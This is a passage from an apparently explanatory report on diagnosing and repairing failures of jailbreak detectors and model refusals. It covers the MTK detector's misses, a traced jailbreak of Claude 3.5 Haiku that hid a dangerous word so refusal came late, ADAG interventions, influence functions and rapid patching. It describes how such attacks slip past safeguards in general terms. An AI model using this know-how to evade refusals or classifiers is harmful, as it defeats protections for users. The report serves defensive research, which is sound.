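| Original | 4.0% / 61.0% | 0.2% / 78.5% | 43.8% / 47.2% | 1.1% / 56.3% |
| 200 ordinary replacements | 0.0% / 55.5% | 0.2% / 78.9% | 35.7% / 41.7% | 0.9% / 55.9% |
| 200 SAA-like replacements | 70.6% / 56.4% | 100% / 72.7% | 32.4% / 9.5% | 100% / 49.2% |

The control matters because swapping references, refitting the forest and moving the threshold could all change the results by themselves. On Llama-3 they changed almost nothing, so the SAA-like prompts in the new references caused both the rise to 100% and the loss of about six points on the other families. On Llama-2, the other families lost about five points whether or not the new references were SAA-like, a loss that an investigator without the control would have blamed on the SAA-like prompts.

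Two other versions, labelled "shuffle" and "random", presumably scramble the added string or replace it with random text. Both still gave 100% detection on Llama-3 and Vicuna, which suggests that the exact string matters little for those models. On Llama-2, the random version gave only 37.6% detection.

Whether the Llama-3 repair is worthwhile depends on how common SAA attacks are. Let q be their share of all attacks, with the rest divided equally among the other families. The change in overall detection is

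0.998q − 0.058(1 − q)

which is positive only if q is above about 5.5%. In the test, where each family counts equally, SAA's share is one in twelve and the repair helps slightly. In traffic where SAA is rarer than one attack in 18, the repaired detector would catch fewer attacks than the broken one.

A simpler fix would have been to block any prompt flagged by either MTK or windowed perplexity, a crude detector that looks for improbable text. On Llama-3, windowed perplexity caught all the tested SAA prompts with a false-positive rate of 1.0%, and MTK's own rate was 3.2%. Together they would have caught every tested SAA prompt and stayed within the 5% false-positive limit, without losing detection of any other attack family. This would not have worked on Vicuna, where windowed perplexity caught only a quarter of the SAA prompts.

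On Mistral, the repair lowered SAA detection and cut average detection for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%, a much larger drop than the control caused. SAA prompts on Mistral had more malicious references near them than harmless prompts did, the reverse of the other models, so the reason for the repair didn't apply. That doesn't explain the large drop for the other families. The released Mistral version also compares a new prompt's activations with reference activations from a neighbouring layer. An obvious next step is to correct this mismatch and repeat the experiment.

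On Vicuna, SAA-like references raised detection to 100%, even though removing the string had barely helped. This shows that the reference set can control whether MTK catches this family, but it doesn't prove that a gap in the reference set caused every original miss.

### The formatting faults

The researchers also found three malicious references with formatting errors in the Llama-2 set, and these often ranked close to SAA prompts. Across 50 versions of the reference set, MTK's AUROC for SAA rose with the number of such errors (rank correlation 0.83). Replacing the faulty references with ordinary ones lowered the AUROC, while replacing ordinary references had much less effect.

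The faults therefore raised MTK's AUROC for this family on Llama-2, which looked respectable at 0.942 partly because damaged text happened to resemble the attack. They had little to do with the attacks missed at the 5% budget, so cleaning the data would have lowered the AUROC without fixing the failure. An investigator who found the faults early could easily have reported them as the cause of the missed attacks. The researchers demonstrated this effect only on Llama-2.

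### A jailbreak traced inside a model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines a jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. The case concerns the model's own refusal, not a separate filter. The prompt asked for dangerous instructions but disguised the key word, so the model had to work it out. The model wrote the word, gave a sentence of instructions, and only then refused.

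The team used attribution graphs to find out why the refusal came so late. They trained a replacement for parts of the model, with 30 million features that are easier to interpret than the model's neurons. For a given prompt and output word, they graphed which features were active and how strongly each influenced the others and the output.

According to the graph, separate features each promoted a different part of the disguised word, and the model combined the parts only by writing them out. Until then, the refusal features had nothing to respond to. Features for the dangerous subject were active once the word was written, but the model had not connected the subject with the user's request for instructions. The two features most plausibly related to refusal reached only about 30% and 10% of the strength they had when the request was worded plainly. Features for harmful requests became active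 when the model's reply restated the request, and the model refused at the start of the next sentence.

A graph of a stand-in model is only a hypothesis about the real one, so the team intervened on Haiku itself. Just after the model had written the word for the dangerous item, they switched on a feature for making that item. Features for harmful requests then became active, and the model could refuse at once. Features that respond to the word in general raised the chance of a refusal to 6% at most. This supports the idea that the model had failed to connect the subject with the request. However, the team had to set the feature to ten times its later strength, and so strong an intervention may show what the model can do more than what it normally does.

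In another intervention, the team switched off features that mark a new sentence, which had seemed to trigger the late refusal. The model refused more directly when they held its attention (the mechanism that moves information between words) fixed, but went on complying when they let attention change too. The late refusal therefore depends partly on attention, which these graphs don't trace. The graphs also can't explain why a feature stayed inactive, which limits their use in finding out why a model failed to refuse.

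The key word that gave evidence of harm appeared only in the reply, so an input classifier would have had to solve the puzzle itself to find it. Anthropic later moved to a classifier that reads the whole exchange, which deals with attacks of this general kind.

### How often such an analysis works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe the published cases as successes and a biased sample. When the method works, a trained person can often see the overall picture within an hour or two. However, failing to find a problem would be weak evidence that none exists.

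Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, collected 926 failures by small models on ordinary tests of instruction-following, agent work, mathematics and coding. For each failure, they looked for the earliest wrong token and an alternative that would have corrected the answer. They found a clean pair in 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the test, or about a fifth overall. For three of the four tests, a map of which input tokens had pushed the model towards the error explained most of these cases. A substantial share of the mathematical errors stayed unexplained even after a more detailed analysis. A guard that answers "safe" or "unsafe" should be easier to study this way, because the right alternative is always known.

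Automation may reduce the work such studies require. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a system that traces neurons, groups them and has language models describe each group. They applied it to a jailbreak that gets Llama-3.1-8B to give harmful medical advice, using about 150 reworded versions of the prompt. They then switched each group off or doubled its strength, and measured how often the original prompt succeeded. With no group changed, it succeeded 28% of the time.

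| Group's description | Correlation with success across versions | Success when switched off | Success when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirects to pill safety | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Responds to the word "ridiculous" | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Deflects towards medication safety | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Frames unsafe pill advice | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

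The first two groups behave as their correlations predict, but the other three do not. For example, the group that supposedly deflects towards safety was less active when the jailbreak worked, so switching it off should have made success more likely. Instead, success fell to zero. Only this intervention showed that the group's description and correlation both predicted the wrong effect.

The case also shows how easily a reproduction can produce a different result. Earlier researchers had reported a success rate of 5.5% for the same prompt. Arora and colleagues used a different model and different instructions to grade the replies, which may account for much of the difference.

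### Tracing a mistake to training examples

The simplest way to find relevant training examples is to compare the failed input's activations with those of every training example and list the nearest neighbours. For MTK, this took almost no extra work because the detector already ranks its references by distance.

A close neighbour need not have had any effect on the decision. Influence functions try to measure the effect, by estimating how the model's penalty on the failed input would change if developers removed one training example and trained again. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the method from statistics to modern machine learning. Leaving out a constant, the estimate is

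I(z, x) = g(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here x is the failed input and z is a training example. The gradient g lists how fast the penalty on an example changes as each weight changes, and H describes how those gradients change with the weights. A positive result means that removing z from the training data would increase the penalty on x, while a negative result means that removing it would reduce the penalty.

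For a linear probe, the gradient is (p − y)h, where p is the score, y is the label (1 for hostile, 0 for harmless) and h is the list of activations. If we ignore the offset b and leave out H, as the crudest approximation does, the formula becomes

I(z, x) = (pₓ − yₓ)(p_z − y_z)(hₓ · h_z)

The influence of a training example on a missed attack is their similarity multiplied by the probe's errors on both. Suppose the probe gives the missed attack a score of 0.1, an error of −0.9. One training example, labelled harmless, has a similarity of 3 and a score of 0.02, so its influence is −0.9 × 0.02 × 3, or about −0.05. Another, also labelled harmless, has a similarity of 2 and a score of 0.40, so its influence is −0.72. The nearest-neighbour method ranks the first example higher, but the influence function ranks the second higher by a wide margin. The second is worth checking because its score is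 high for an example labelled harmless, so it may be mislabelled.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports that influence functions often return outliers and mislabelled images, while a method that compares only gradient directions returns look-alikes. Outliers make poor explanations, but finding mislabelled examples is useful for cleaning a dataset.

The theory is less reliable for deep networks because the formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the penalty, which it rarely has. The formula also considers one removal at a time, so if 200 near-copies taught the mistake together, each may appear harmless. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested the method by training small language models with and without the sentences that teach a particular point of grammar. They checked how many of the ten most influential sentences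 came from the group they had removed. With their largest model, the best influence method scored 86% on one point of grammar but only 30% on another, where a keyword search scored 100%. For facts, the best result was 35%. Many of the top-ten sentences from outside the removed group were indirectly relevant, but the researchers warn that the method can lead people to blame or delete the wrong data.

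A test closer to classifier work gives a similar picture. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations, trained models on the mixture and tried to find the unsafe examples again. They then made the task harder by adding safe look-alikes, such as harmful requests that the model politely refuses. These are the average precision scores, on which 1 is perfect, with Llama-3.1-8B as the trained model:

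| Method | Ordinary conversations | With safe look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS, which compares gradients | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Plain gradient similarity | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| WildGuard, a released guard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.782 | 0.766 |

Nearest-neighbour search did best on the easy version, but the look-alikes in the hard version lowered its performance far more because it matches style as much as intent. They hardly affected guards that simply read the examples. LESS slightly beat nearest-neighbour search on an older, smaller model. So tracing is a decent way to list suspect examples, but someone then has to remove or relabel them, retrain the model and check whether the failure goes away. Jiao and colleagues did this with the 30 examples LESS ranked highest, and the retrained models behaved more safely.

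### Repair from a few observed attacks

Developers can sometimes patch a classifier without knowing why it failed. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed catching new jailbreaks early and training against them at once. They took one successful example of each of six jailbreaking strategies and had a language model write about 1,000 imitations of each example, using other harmful requests. They then fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on the imitations and harmless prompts, and set its threshold to keep the old refusal rate.

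Averaged over three main models, this cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by 99.6%, and of altered versions by 93.6%. Much of the reduction came from the imitations. Across both sets of attacks, the success rate was 12% when the team trained on the observed examples alone and about 1.3% with all the imitations. Using text-matching rules written by a model instead also worked well on familiar attacks, but much less well on the altered ones.

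The results are impressive, but every strategy in the test was also used in the repair, so nobody measured whether the patched guard got worse at catching other attacks, as happened with MTK. The harmless test prompts came from the same collection as the harmless training prompts, which probably makes the refusal rate look lower than it would be on other harmless prompts, as Peng and colleagues partly acknowledge. The altered attacks were also written in advance, not by people trying to beat the patched guard.

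Later work supports the basic idea. Akhi made the same repair on a small scale by adding 24 examples of encoded and split-up attacks. Anthropic did so in production with a new classifier against the Amazon technique, but it caused more false alarms. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) treats detection as a continuing problem, in which attacks keep changing after the detector is in use.

Peng and colleagues say that rapid repair depends on the developer noticing a new jailbreak quickly, updating the system quickly, and being able to tolerate the failures in between. Relying on it is reasonable when the failures are rude emails, but not when a single answer could do serious damage, because even a patch the next day would come too late.

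### What a collection of cases leaves out

A failure becomes a case only if someone notices it. A user whose harmless question gets blocked may complain, but an attacker whose prompt gets through has every reason to keep quiet. The attacks that operators do discover are probably the conspicuous ones. Suppose that a filter misses 200 attacks disguised as office business and 100 that contain strange strings, and that staff notice 5% of the former and 50% of the latter. The case file will contain 10 of one and 50 of the other, so the rarer problem looks five times as common. (These figures are invented.)

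Records of individual failures can't give a failure rate, because they leave out the attacks that the classifier stopped. Twelve misses in a month could come from twelve thousand attacks or from twelve million. Calculating the rate requires a count of everything tested or received, which closer study of the twelve misses can't provide.

Hindsight bias is harder to guard against. Once an investigator knows that a prompt got through, almost any odd feature of it looks like the reason, and the formatting faults in MTK's references would have made a convincing explanation. Trying many changes increases the risk of error. If each of 20 irrelevant changes independently has a 5% chance of tipping a borderline decision, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The obvious remedy is to write down predictions before testing. Lindsey and colleagues chose their feature labels and groups before they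 measured the effects of interventions, which helps, although they did not formally register their hypotheses or run a blind comparison.

Researchers can also easily generalise too far from one example. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) compares the graphs for one harmless prompt and one failed attack. All 19 connections in the attack's graph were already strong in the harmless prompt's, which suggests that the attack closed off existing pathways instead of creating new ones. The researchers appropriately use this pair to illustrate changes they measured separately. The MTK repair would have looked like a general solution if Tehabsim and colleagues had tested it only on Llama-3.

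### What a shared case record should contain

Few outsiders can check a case study unless the investigator publishes more than a story about it. A useful record would include at least the following:

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Input | The exact text, with its formatting and any surrounding template or documents |
| System | Versions of the classifier and main model, threshold, calibration and reference data, random seeds |
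| Decisions | The score and verdict from every layer, and the main model's reply |
| Label | Who judged the input hostile or harmless, under which policy |
| Discovery | How the failure came to light, and how many inputs people had checked |
| Experiments | Every change tried, including those that had no effect, with repeat runs |
| Cause | The proposed cause, the predictions made beforehand and the alternatives still open |
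| Repair | Results on the same attack, other attacks and harmless inputs, before and after |

Decisions need to be recorded carefully in a layered system, where several filters may have acted on the same input. *ChannelGuard* (2026), which describes defences for groups of cooperating AI agents, stores each run's final output, gate decisions, call log and verifier reports. A fixed rule then assigns the run to one of six classes, such as leaked, blocked by a gate or stopped by the provider's own filter. Anyone who applies the rule to the stored run will get the same class, which avoids disputes over which layer to credit. But the rule stops at the first match, so a run that both a gate and the provider's filter would have stopped is credited only to the gate. The record should therefore keep every decision as well as the class.

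The record of a missed attack should include the main model's reply, because the attack may have done no harm. Tehabsim and colleagues checked by hand 40 replies that an automatic grader had counted as harmful, and found only three that contained anything someone could act on. A developer with limited time should investigate those three first.

Publishing everything would also help attackers. The input itself may be a working jailbreak. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces gaps in a model's refusals to badly calibrated training examples, points out that someone with full access to a model could use the same method to find examples whose removal would weaken it. Developers could share the complete record with other developers and trusted testers, and publish a version that describes the attack only in general terms. The public version can still include the control experiments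 and the results on other attacks, which readers need most in order to judge the repair.
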